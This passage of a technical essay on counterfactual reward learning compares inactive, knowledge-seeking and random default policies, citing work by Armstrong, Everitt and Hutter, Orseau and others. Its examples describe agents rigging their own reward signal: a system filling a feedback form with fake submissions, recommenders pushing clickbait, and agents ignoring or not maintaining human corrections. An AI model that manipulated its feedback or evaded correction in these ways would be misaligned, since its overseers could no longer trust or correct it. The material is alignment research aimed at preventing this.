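Armstrong and O'Rourke use the first formula to prove that $Y$ is unriggable. The inner sum depends on the default policy, not the agent's own. The outer factor is the agent's belief about a past state. The agent's actions can make that belief more accurate, but they cannot shift it in a direction the agent could predict.

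Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the definition to a robot that works at the door of a concert and later at the bar. At the door, it can give someone a wristband marking them as an adult, refuse them one, or check their ID. Half of the people are adults, and two-thirds look like adults. Human staff check one person in a hundred after the robot has guessed, and correct any mistake. The robot loses 1 for each mistake they correct and 1 for each check it makes itself. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Its best plan is to give everybody a wristband, which earns an average reward of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to those who look like adults.

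The event $X$ is that the customer has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke choose checking every ID as the default policy, so $Y$ is effectively the event that the customer is an adult. The corrected robot gives wristbands and drinks to exactly the people it believes are adults. The default policy would perform badly, with an average score of −1, but that doesn't matter because the robot never has to follow it.

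The example does not include a passive default, but its rules are enough to calculate the result. Suppose the default policy hands out no wristbands and checks no IDs. An adult would get a wristband only if the human staff happened to check, which has a probability of 0.01, and a minor would never get one. So $I_Y$ is at most 0.01, and serving a drink is worth at most 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. The robot refuses to serve anyone, even an adult whose ID it has just seen. $Y$ is still unriggable and the passive policy would have manipulated nobody, but it wouldn't have found out anyone's age.

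### The safe policy in the grid of rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's safe policy has a more active part than its name suggests. In their grid, the reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The weights start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and the safe policy's visit to the user reverses both.

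The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The table uses Everitt and Hutter's reward formula to compare the safe policy with two others. It gives the reward per step for three possible contents of the goal area, after the default policy has affected the weights.

| Default policy | Diamond weight, rock weight | Diamond only | Both rocks only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the user and stay | +1, −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
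| Stand still at the start | −1, +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and cross the diamond weight once | +1, +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The counterfactual agent fetches the diamond under the first default policy, both rocks under the second, and everything under the third. Standing still is the least intrusive of the three policies, but it leaves the original mistake uncorrected. The safe policy is cautious because it keeps off the weights and stays where the user can correct it again, but it is useful only because of the visit.

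This creates a difficulty for the principle of minimal influence, which taken literally favours standing still, because the visit changes the reward function and standing still does not. Its defenders need to distinguish prompting people to give their judgement from distorting it. That distinction is easy to draw in the grid, where the user's square and the weights are in different places, but much less clear with people, because how one asks a question can affect the answer. In the 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter suggest training the safe policy in a sealed-off simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level. Such a policy should be able to find the user and would presumably be poor at manipulation.

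### What counts as doing nothing

Designers who want an inactive default have to define inaction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes two definitions from research on side effects, the unwanted changes a system makes while carrying out its task. Researchers use these definitions to measure a system's impact. In the first, the agent takes a "no operation" action at every step from the beginning. In the second, the stepwise version, the agent behaves as it really did until the latest step and then does nothing.

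Only the first definition is suitable for counterfactual reward learning. Suppose AIgov fills its web form with fake submissions on Monday. If the imagined world branches off on Tuesday, it still contains those submissions, and AIgov has influenced its own target. The default policy therefore has to start before the agent has done anything.

Inaction can be unsafe even if the agent starts early. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot but would probably crash a car on a highway. This is true even at the first step if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Similarly, if AIgov ran the water supply by doing nothing, the taps would run dry and the imagined feedback would be largely complaints. Experts can sometimes write a safe policy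 by hand, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider finding a safe default for tasks that need continuous control an open problem in general.

One way round this is to let a human keep doing the job. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal for agents that can hand over any decision to a human. The proposed baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over. Kosoy's baseline is a standard for judging performance, but the policy of always handing over could also serve as a source of feedback. The car would stay on the road, but AIgov would again learn about buses and not about trams.

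### Silence, and reactions to an idle machine

An agent that is switched on but idle also differs from one that was never switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the agent that was never switched on as their baseline. They imagine that the signal to start the AI travels along a wire and has a tiny chance of being interrupted, perhaps because part of its path runs through an unstable gas. The AI compares the actual world with one in which the signal failed. They acknowledge that if the signal failed, the designers would probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try again.

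If the default policy is inactive, the data for an agent that learns from feedback would include people's reactions to its inactivity. Someone who buys a household robot that never moves will press its buttons, send it for repair or ask for a refund. These reactions are sincere and unmanipulated, but they are about what seems to be a broken robot, so a reward predictor trained on them would learn little about housework.

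Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active. Any difference between the worlds where it is active and inactive then comes from its decisions rather than from its existence. A default policy could use the same precaution, so that people would not react to seeing the AI idle. They would also have no reason to give it feedback, so the AI would have to learn from what people say and do for their own purposes.

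An agent with an inactive default policy may still learn more than one would expect about what people want. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that learns what people care about from the state of their surroundings, on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. A vase that has stood on a table for years is evidence that someone wants it there. The agent can use this evidence without asking anyone, and the default policy doesn't need to act to produce it. But Lindner and colleagues also divide a reward function into a part for the task and a part for how to treat the environment in general, and the state of a room is mainly evidence about the second part, since a kitchen's contents show where the plates belong but not what its owner wants for dinner.

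### Corrections that the agent ignores

The less the default policy does, the more the agent's real behaviour will differ from it, and the more likely people are to object to something that would never have happened under the default. A counterfactual agent still takes some of these objections into account, because real feedback helps it predict the feedback it would have received under the default. If the user sees a pile of rocks and objects to it, the user would probably also have ruled out rocks when the agent visited under the safe policy, so the agent responds to the objection as it should. But the user would not have objected to the inconveniently placed diamond under the safe policy.

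Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows how this could go wrong for a recommender system. Clickbait gets a higher rating at first, but users who receive it become disillusioned and rate everything lower. They would have kept their trust if they had never received it. An objective based on the inaction policy therefore keeps scoring clickbait as a trusting user would, even after the real user has become disillusioned.

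The system can also disregard the real person's later feelings when it does exactly what that person asked for. In another of their examples, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does not pursue it. With encouragement from his AI assistant, he would become one and hate it. He would have kept longing to be a poet if left alone, so the objective rewards the assistant for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would then rate his life at −10 per step.

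Designers cannot fix this just by letting real corrections change the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept a similar limit for the policy counterfactual, which they say is not useful if people want to control the agent through the event $X$ in the actual world.

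Everitt and Hutter respond by letting the user replace the whole learning process. They design the agent to choose each action as if the current process would stay in place until the end, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking a replacement. If the agent starts to disregard corrections, the user can install a process that always returns whatever reward function the system currently has. From then on, the user's corrections take effect immediately.

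This removes the worst consequence of a badly chosen default policy, which is that nobody could overrule it. It also has drawbacks. After the change the agent no longer anticipates corrections, so it may spend the morning moving rocks into the goal area and the afternoon taking them out again. Since it ignores the possibility of replacement, it has no reason to keep the means of replacement in working order. The user also has to notice the problem. The agent's behaviour can still affect whether the user steps in, so the system as a whole is not uninfluenceable, and the user's protection comes from how the agent plans.

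### Tasks that need no prompting

An inactive default policy is good enough when people would have formed the relevant judgement without the agent and expressed it where the agent could find it. The choice between tidying and cooking is one such case. Another is a cleaning robot whose designers have already specified the cleaning task and which only has to learn what to leave alone. A recommender system meant to leave its users' political opinions unchanged could also rely on what those users would have thought without it.

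The default policy has to do a little more in the concert and grid examples. The customer's age and the user's wish for diamonds already exist as facts, but someone has to check or visit to learn them. A cautious policy that asks one well-chosen question is enough, provided the designers know in advance what to ask and whom.

Neither kind of policy helps much when people's views depend on an experience that only the agent would give them. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be valuable mainly because they influence people. An objective based on inaction rules out any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway. A tutoring agent, for example, could find out whether a pupil who understands algebra is glad of it only if its default policy taught some algebra.

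## The case for a knowledge-seeking default policy

A default policy that leaves people alone cannot find out what they would think of things they have never experienced. Armstrong's other suggestion in 2017 was a pure learning policy, whose only aim is to find out which reward function is right. This policy has no incentive to bias the answer, because it does equally well with any answer. By contrast, a child that will collect either a banker's reward or a doctor's may prefer one parent's advice to the other's. Armstrong thought that a pure learner could be dangerous if unconstrained. Making it the default policy is one way to constrain it, since the real agent only works out what the learner would have heard and never has to behave like it. He also warned that a badly defined learning process could have troublesome incentives of its own.

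Everitt and Hutter had a different reason, coverage, for considering a knowledge-seeking policy of a kind Laurent Orseau had defined.

A default policy, like the concert robot's rule of checking every ID, doesn't have to collect reward, so the usual objection to pure exploration has little force here. Ordinary agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they know because an agent that only explores collects little reward.

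### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises its expected reward. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau (2014) objected that AIXI depends on a teacher to supply the rewards, and proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its goal is to explore its whole world.

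In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained why a knowledge-seeking agent would not tamper with its inputs as a reward seeker might. An agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment, but it can't fake knowledge this way because it already knows whatever it would plant. If AIgov were a knowledge seeker, it could fill its web form with invented preferences, but it would learn nothing from reading them.

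*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the two versions of Orseau's agent, which measure knowledge differently. Let $e_{1:m}$ be everything the agent perceives from its first step to step $m$, the last step it plans for. As before, $\xi$ is the agent's belief and $\nu$ is a single hypothesis about the environment. The probability of $e_{1:m}$ under a policy $\pi$ is $\xi(e_{1:m} \mid \pi)$ according to the belief and $\nu(e_{1:m} \mid \pi)$ according to the hypothesis.

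The earlier version seeks entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. For an agent that has not yet acted, the value of a policy is

$$V_H^\pi = -\sum_{e_{1:m}} \xi(e_{1:m} \mid \pi)\, \log_2 \xi(e_{1:m} \mid \pi).$$

This agent does whatever makes its own future observations hardest to predict. The later version comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, and it seeks information:

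$$V_I^\pi = \sum_\nu \xi(\nu) \sum_{e_{1:m}} \nu(e_{1:m} \mid \pi)\, \log_2 \frac{\nu(e_{1:m} \mid \pi)}{\xi(e_{1:m} \mid \pi)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals the agent's belief in $\nu$ after the observations divided by its belief before them. The formula therefore gives the expected information gain in bits, which is how far the agent expects its observations to move its beliefs. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

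Splitting the logarithm shows how the two versions are related:

$$V_I^\pi = V_H^\pi - \sum_\nu \xi(\nu)\, H_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $H_\nu^\pi$ is the entropy that the observations would still have if the agent knew that $\nu$ was true. This entropy is pure noise, and the information-seeking agent subtracts it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two versions are the same in a deterministic environment, because there is no noise.

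The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents can behave very differently in a noisy environment. If a detuned television shows one of 1,024 patterns at random at every step, each pattern is worth $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits to the entropy-seeking agent. A parent's answer is worth only one bit, so the agent watches the television. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that his earlier agent might do this forever. The television is worth 10 − 10 = 0 bits to the information-seeking agent, because the patterns carry no information about which world it is in.

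The information-seeking agent can still learn from a random process if it is uncertain about the probabilities involved. For example, a lamp might flash either red or green, and the agent might think it equally likely that the lamp shows red nine times in ten or one time in ten. The first flash has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 is noise, so the agent expects to learn 0.53 bits. It will want to see more flashes, but its expected total gain can never exceed 1 bit, its initial uncertainty about which kind of lamp it is. Eventually another source becomes more informative. Orseau expected the later agent to move between sources of information for this reason, instead of fixing on one.

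Leike and Hutter describe another way an entropy-seeking agent can go wrong when its hypotheses allow the environment to end. Their example has two equally likely environments. Action $\alpha$ produces a 0 in one and a 1 in the other, each with probability 0.1, while action $\beta$ produces a 0 in both with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the environment ends. Only $\alpha$ can help the agent identify its environment. But if the agent puts the raw probabilities into the entropy formula, $\alpha$ is worth $-2 \times 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.43$ and $\beta$ is worth $-0.5 \log_2 0.5 = 0.5$, so it chooses $\beta$ and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one corrects this by making $\alpha$ worth one bit and $\beta$ worth zero.

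### What the theorems guarantee

A Bayesian agent that follows some other policy eventually learns to predict the results of that policy, but Leike and Hutter point out that it does not generally learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Knowledge-seeking agents do better. In deterministic computable environments, both versions of the knowledge-seeking agent are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of the agent's policy converges to the best possible value with probability 1. The information-seeking version also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Orseau and colleagues prove this for stochastic environments too, and their theory covers any countable set of hypotheses. They also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps. An agent in a trap might predict its observations perfectly because they never changed, but it could learn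 nothing else.

This result makes the information-seeking agent an attractive default policy. The default policy has to produce data relevant to plans that nobody has carried out, and the information-seeking agent eventually gathers enough data to predict the results of any action.

This guarantee has limits, however. It concerns the long run, whereas a counterfactual agent evaluating a plan up to step $k$ uses feedback from only $k$ imagined steps. If the plan covers one year, the imagined learner has only one year to learn. The guarantee also concerns everything the agent perceives, but the reward predictor trains only on the imagined feedback data $\tilde d_{1:k}$, not the imagined observations. A knowledge-seeking policy could therefore learn a great deal about the city's water pipes without giving the predictor anything useful.

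It is also unclear whether anyone could build such a policy. Leike and Hutter prove that, for either version, an ordinary computer can approach a nearly optimal policy only in the limit. Its provisional answers will eventually be right, but nobody can tell when they are. A real default policy would therefore be an approximation, and the theorems would not automatically apply to it.

Later work in this tradition uses the same idea to improve agents that do pursue reward. Lattimore's BayesExp, as Leike and Hutter describe it, explores whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise maximises reward. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* presents Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable probabilistic environment,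 provided it plans only a bounded distance ahead. Nobody had known whether this was possible. Unlike these agents, a default policy doesn't have to decide when to stop exploring.

### The child's question in bits

The child's career choice shows what a knowledge-seeking default policy would do with a small set of questions. The calculations here and in the next part apply the formulas above and do not come from the papers.

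With four equally likely worlds, the child's uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If it asks the mother, the answer "banker" leaves BB and BD, and "doctor" leaves DB and DD. In both cases the two remaining worlds are equally likely, so the uncertainty falls to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Asking the mother therefore yields one bit of information, and by the same reasoning so does asking the father.

A policy with time for one question is indifferent between the parents, even though its choice fixes the child's career in BD and DB. Something unrelated to the child's interests has to break the tie, such as the order in which a programmer listed the actions. In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld, how far ahead the policy plans can break it. The father is one step from the starting square, the mother is two, and the parents are three steps apart. Suppose the second parent asked still answers, but only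 the first answer counts. A policy that plans two or three steps ahead can reach either parent but not both, so it is indifferent. A policy that plans four steps ahead can collect both bits, but only by visiting the father first, which makes his answer the target. With five or more steps, it can visit them in either order and is indifferent again.

Slight differences in predictability can also determine which parent the child asks. If the mother will say "banker" with probability 0.6 and the father with probability 0.5, her answer is worth 0.97 bits and his is worth 1, so a child with one question asks the father. The policy favours the parent whose answer is harder to predict, who may not have better judgement. The information-seeking version at least gives no value to noise. If the father decides by tossing a coin when the child asks, his answer is worth nothing under this version, so the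 child asks the mother. Under the entropy-seeking version, his answer would still be worth one bit.

The result is worse if the agent already knows both answers. Its uncertainty is then zero, so every action is worth zero bits. The policy may happen to ask a parent, but it has no reason to, and if it does not ask, the reward predictor gets no data. In the gridworld, a child that asks nobody goes for the money. A child that was certain from the start that both parents would say "doctor" could therefore end up with the banker's reward.

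### Whose uncertainty, and about what

The problem in the last example is that the agent knows the answers but the reward predictor does not. Everitt and Hutter's design separates the agent from the reward predictor, so a knowledge-seeking default policy could aim to reduce the uncertainty of either.

If the default policy is meant to reduce the agent's uncertainty, the designers must also choose when to measure that uncertainty. The agent learns as it acts, so a default policy that depended on its latest beliefs would no longer be fixed. Suppose that the mother will say "banker" with probability 0.9 and the father with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Her answer would provide 0.47 bits of information on average and his would provide 1 bit, so a default policy with one question asks him, and the chance that "banker" is the right career is 0.5. Now suppose the real child asks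 the father first. Once the child knows his answer, the default policy switches to asking the mother, and the child can foresee before asking him that this will raise the chance of "banker" to 0.9. A child that prefers the banker's reward would therefore ask the father in order to make his answer irrelevant, which means the learning process can be rigged again.

The designers therefore have to fix the default policy's starting beliefs. They could use the agent's own initial beliefs, but a capable agent may already predict many people's answers. They could instead give the default policy deliberately ignorant beliefs, such as that all four worlds are equally likely. The default policy would then ask a parent no matter how much the real agent knew.

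The alternative is to measure the reward predictor's uncertainty. Suppose the predictor starts by assigning the two careers equal probability of being right, and models the mother as right 90% of the time and the father as right 70% of the time. Her answer then provides 0.53 bits of information about the right career, and his provides 0.12. These figures stay the same even if the agent knows both answers in advance. The table compares this case with the others and adds one in which the parents agree 80% of the time.

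| Whose uncertainty, and about what | Asking the mother (bits) | Asking the father (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's, about the world, with four equally likely worlds | 1 | 1 |
| The agent's, about the world, if the parents agree four times in five | 1 | 1 |
| The agent's, about the mother's answer, if the parents agree four times in five | 1 | 0.28 |
| The agent's, about the world, if it knows both answers | 0 | 0 |
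| The predictor's, about the right career, if the mother is right 90% of the time and the father 70% | 0.53 | 0.12 |

If the predictor's uncertainty counts, Orseau's argument that an agent cannot fake knowledge no longer applies, because it requires the agent that acts to also be the one that learns. AIgov knows which preferences it has invented, but a naive predictor does not, so each fake submission would change the predictor's beliefs as much as a real one. A default policy that maximised the predictor's information gain might then have AIgov fill in the form itself. This raises the question, discussed later, of whether an agent can seek information without distorting it.

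The table also shows that it matters what the uncertainty is about. If the parents usually agree, both answers are equally informative about the world, but the father's gives only 0.28 bits about what the mother would say. In a city, the difference between information about the world and information about what the teachers would say would be much greater. A policy that seeks knowledge of the world could easily gain more bits by surveying the soil or counting cars at a new junction than by asking residents whether they want a tram. Orseau designed an agent that needs no teacher, but a default policy is meant to find out what the teachers would say.

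Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, makes the related criticism that information gain ignores how rewards are distributed. He defines a measure of exploration that takes this distribution into account, and uses it to give a necessary and sufficient condition for learning to act optimally in every environment the agent considers possible. Information about soil would count for less on a measure like this if it didn't affect what the agent should do.

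A knowledge-seeking default policy raises a further difficulty, because the data it collects defines the agent's reward function. To choose its questions, the policy needs some belief about the right reward function before there is any data. A Bayesian predictor can supply one, as it did in the example, but only because somebody decided that the mother was more reliable. If the two reliability figures were swapped, the default policy would ask the father first. Such a policy would also give up much of the scheme's freedom to use any reward predictor, because an ordinary neural network does not provide a probability for each possible reward function.

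The designers of a knowledge-seeking default policy therefore have to specify whether it should reduce the agent's uncertainty or the predictor's, and whether that uncertainty is about the world or the reward. Reducing the predictor's uncertainty about the reward is closest to what reward learning needs, but that uncertainty is also the hardest to define.

### Exploring when rewards are hidden

Recent research on ordinary reinforcement learning addresses a similar problem, in which an agent can see its rewards only under certain conditions. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies this problem using monitored Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent moving between states, where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which has its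 own states, actions and penalties and determines whether the agent sees the reward it has just earned. The reward counts towards the agent's total either way.

The main example is a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty. The best plan is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pushing it at least once.

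Many exploration methods rely on optimism. They start with high estimates for everything untried, so that the agent tries each option and lowers the estimates that prove too high. This fails in the corridor, where the agent estimates that both coins are equally valuable, that the left one is nearer and that pressing the button is a waste. It takes the left coin and observes no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate and takes the left coin again. Methods based on information gain can overcome some of these limitations, since they may choose an action that yields little reward but provides a lot of information. But Parisi and colleagues note that explicit calculations with beliefs can be intractable even in small problems.

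Their own method replaces beliefs with counts. Let $N_t(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ by time $t$. At each step the agent picks the pair with the lowest count as its goal, $(s^G, a^G)$, and calculates

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t(s^G, a^G)}.$$

If $\beta_t$ is above a fixed threshold $\bar\beta$, the agent travels to the goal state and takes the goal action. Otherwise it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. To learn how to reach goals, it learns a separate function for each state-action pair, as if visiting that pair earned a reward of 1. The agent can always observe whether it has reached a goal, so it can learn these functions even when it cannot observe the real rewards.

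Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent visits every pair infinitely often while the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero. If there are $K$ pairs and the agent can reach any goal within an expected $\bar D$ steps, then its expected share of exploration up to time $t$ is less than

$$\frac{K \bar D}{t} \cdot \Big(1 + \frac{\log t}{\bar\beta}\Big).$$

They tested the method in small grids and similar environments, where a large coin was worth 1 and distracting small coins were worth 0.1. One grid had quicksand that stopped the agent from moving and toxic clouds that cost it 10. Each environment came in an ordinary version and with five monitors of increasing difficulty:

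- The first hid each positive or negative reward with a probability of one half.
- With the second, the agent could pay 0.2 to see the current reward.
- The third had a button that turned monitoring on and off, at a cost of 0.2 per step while it was on.
- The fourth offered several experts who charged 0.2, only one of whom was available at a time.
- The fifth showed rewards only after a correct sequence of actions that cost 0.2 each, and a mistake sent the agent back to the beginning.

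The experiments compared the new method with four others over 100 runs each: pure optimism, random exploration, a bonus for rarely visited states, and a bonus based on confidence bounds. Optimism did very well when all rewards were visible and the environment was deterministic. When rewards were hidden, the other four methods mostly settled on poor policies, even if the monitor hid rewards at random. Only the new method found the best policy in the great majority of runs for every environment and monitor. It also observed far more rewards during training, because it did not avoid penalized actions.

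A default policy could use only the exploring half of this method. In the corridor, it would push the button in the imagined world, and the real agent would take the large coin. Counts also avoid two of the difficulties described above. They do not depend on what the agent already knows, so the policy would visit both parents even if their answers were no surprise, and they require no prior belief about the reward.

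But a policy based on counts treats every action in every state as equally worth trying. Trying them all is feasible with a few dozen states but not for a city, and Parisi and colleagues leave larger and continuous problems to future work. The agent would also have to enter the toxic clouds to visit every state. Their convergence result for the monitored setting assumes that the agent can keep returning to every state, that each reward is visible under some condition, and that the monitor does not change the rewards. For AIgov, the last assumption means that asking residents about a tram line does not change their opinions of it.

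### When curiosity bonuses mislead

Researchers who train exploring agents in practice often add a bonus to the agent's reward, for example whenever it fails to predict its next observation. Such a bonus can have the opposite of the intended effect. An agent with a bonus for prediction errors may get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, and an agent with a bonus for correct predictions may sit forever in front of a blank wall. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain both failures by comparing the bonus with what the information is worth to the agent. They define the value of information as

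$$\text{VOI}(s_t, h_t) = V^*(s_t, h_t) - V^*(s_t, h_0),$$

where $V^*(s_t, h_t)$ is the reward that the best possible learner would expect from state $s_t$ onwards if it knew the history $h_t$, and $h_0$ is the history at the very start. Watching the television adds to the history, but the best possible learner could not use it to earn more, so its value is zero. A new section of a maze has positive value even if it is empty, because the learner then has less left to search.

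Lidayan and colleagues then ask which bonuses are safe to use even when they are poor guides to this value. Their answer is a bonus of the form

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}),$$

where $\phi$ is any score for the history so far and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards. When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses, the intermediate scores cancel and only a constant remains. They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best way of learning unchanged if and only if it has this form. For an agent that is learning a fixed policy, they prove a further result. If $\phi$ has an upper limit and never decreases, then the bonus eventually stops making any significant difference to which policy is best.

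One of their experiments uses 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, of 10. With $\phi$ equal to the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and then settled on the right one. Once it has tried all 100, the formula gives every lever the same bonus. They compared this with a bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. With natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in a row earns a bonus of about 23, which is more than the right lever's reward. In results averaged over 32 runs, the agent with the entropy bonus went back and forth between the right lever and the others.

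Another experiment uses Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must build up momentum by rolling back and forth before it can climb out of a valley. The agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. A bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley helped at first, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as $\phi$ prevented this but did not speed up learning. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far prevented it and also sped up learning.

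These guarantees protect an underlying reward from the bonus, and a default policy has no underlying reward. The advice to score the total learned so far, instead of the novelty of the latest observation, still applies. A default policy scored this way eventually has no reason to keep watching the television. Lidayan and colleagues count information gain among the bonuses that naturally fit their further result, but this is only roughly true if $\phi$ is the agent's certainty. A red flash from the lamp makes the agent more certain, and a green flash straight afterwards returns it to its original certainty, so $\phi$ falls. Scoring the greatest certainty so far would avoid this, just as scoring the greatest distance did for the car.

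Their definition of the value of information also accounts for the stakes, which a count of bits ignores. In the gridworld with four equally likely worlds and the mother as judge, her answer provides one bit whether the stethoscope's reward is 1 or 10, but it raises the child's average score by only 0.1 if the reward is 1 and by 4.6 if it is 10. A default policy that had time for only one of two such questions should ask the one with more at stake. It can identify that question only if its designers have already given it a set of possible reward functions and the stakes under each.

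## The case for a random default policy with importance sampling

Unlike a knowledge-seeking default policy, a random policy doesn't require anyone to choose a belief about what there is to learn. It picks each action by chance, regardless of what has happened so far, so it stays fixed however much the agent learns. Everitt and Hutter want the imagined feedback to come from a policy that is "not under optimization pressure", and a random policy meets that condition. It has no aim, so it does not steer people on purpose. Given enough time, it also reaches everything random actions can reach, which is why the random walk in the theorem on decoupled feedback eventually collects every report.

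A random policy can still disturb its feedback by accident. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a random walker sometimes steps on the squares that hold the weights, and each visit flips one. But accidents of this kind tend to cancel out. Suppose that after a long walk the visits to the user and to the rock weight have come in random order, each equally likely to be next. The weight is right if an even number of flips has followed the user's last correction, which has a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. By the same reasoning the diamond weight is right two times in three. The average weights are then +1/3 for diamonds and −1/3 for rocks, so a counterfactual agent would still fetch the diamond and leave the rocks. (This calculation, like the others below unless a source is named, is an illustration and does not come from the papers.)

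### The expert and the fool

Errors in feedback do not cancel if they all point the same way. In the first version of Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper, a random walker also appears in the grid with the reliable expert and the fool who praises everything. The walker is an agent with the stationary reward function, not a default policy. It judges its plans only by past feedback, so it has no reason to seek or avoid either adviser, and it may wander until it meets one by chance. On the paper's map it is much more likely to visit the expert than the fool, so it usually ends up with the right objective. Everitt and Hutter add in a footnote that designers of real systems should always make correct feedback significantly more probable than incorrect feedback.

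That advantage comes from the map. In a straight corridor with the expert $a$ steps away at one end and the fool $b$ steps away at the other, a random walker meets the expert first with probability $b/(a+b)$. This probability is 75% when the expert is two steps away and the fool is six, and 50% when the walker starts in the middle.

A random default policy is also in a worse position than this walker, because it keeps wandering after it gets an answer. If a walker stays where it is for a step whenever it bumps into the end of the corridor, then over a long walk it spends equal time on every square, so it gets answers from the fool as often as from the expert, wherever it started.

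The counterfactual agent then averages over all the walks the default policy might have taken, so a minority of bad feedback can make it behave badly every time. An appendix to the 2019 paper has a version of the example without a map. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already said so. The agent acts twice. Each time it can ask the expert, ask the fool (who in this version always says "rock"), pick up a rock (which always works), or try for a diamond (which works one time in four). It scores 1 whenever the object it just gathered matches the latest feedback. Everitt and Hutter calculate that an ordinary reinforcement learner values asking the fool and then taking a rock at 1, and trying twice for a diamond at 0.5. A counterfactual agent whose default policy avoids the fool values the first plan at 0 and the second at 0.5.

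If the default policy chooses among the four actions at random, the latest feedback comes from the fool with probability 1/4 after the first action and 3/8 after the second. Trying twice for a diamond is then worth 0.25 × 3/4 + 0.25 × 5/8 ≈ 0.34, while taking a rock twice is worth 1/4 + 3/8 ≈ 0.63. The agent therefore gathers rocks, although the imagined feedback favours diamonds more often than not. Because rocks are four times easier to get, the agent prefers them whenever the probability that the latest feedback is the fool's exceeds 1/5. The footnote's advice is therefore too weak for a counterfactual agent, because how much more probable correct feedback has to be depends on how much easier the wrong objective is to achieve.

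### Simulating one policy to learn about another

Random behaviour rarely produces any particular piece of feedback, so most simulations of a random default policy would contain nothing useful. Importance sampling instead simulates a different policy, called the proposal, and weights the results to correct for the difference.

Take a single hypothesis $\nu$ about the environment, and let $\tilde h$ be an imagined history of actions $\tilde a_i$, observations $\tilde o_i$ and feedback $\tilde d_i$ up to step $k$. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

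$$P(\tilde h \mid \pi, \nu) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi(\tilde a_i \mid \tilde h_{<i})\; \nu(\tilde o_i \tilde d_i \mid \tilde h_{<i}\, \tilde a_i).$$

Under this hypothesis, the counterfactual reward of a plan is the average of $RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid \tilde d_{1:k})$ over histories drawn with the default policy. Multiplying and dividing each term by the history's probability under the proposal leaves the average unchanged:

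$$\sum_{\tilde h} P(\tilde h \mid \pi_{\text{default}}, \nu)\, RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid \tilde d_{1:k}) = \sum_{\tilde h} P(\tilde h \mid \pi_{\text{prop}}, \nu)\; w(\tilde h)\; RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid \tilde d_{1:k}).$$

The weight $w(\tilde h)$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. The factors that belong to the environment are the same in both, so they cancel:

$$w(\tilde h) = \frac{P(\tilde h \mid \pi_{\text{default}}, \nu)}{P(\tilde h \mid \pi_{\text{prop}}, \nu)} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_{\text{default}}(\tilde a_i \mid \tilde h_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{prop}}(\tilde a_i \mid \tilde h_{<i})}.$$

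To use this, the agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs, which it has already updated on the real events, and simulates one history under the proposal. After $N$ such draws, its estimate is

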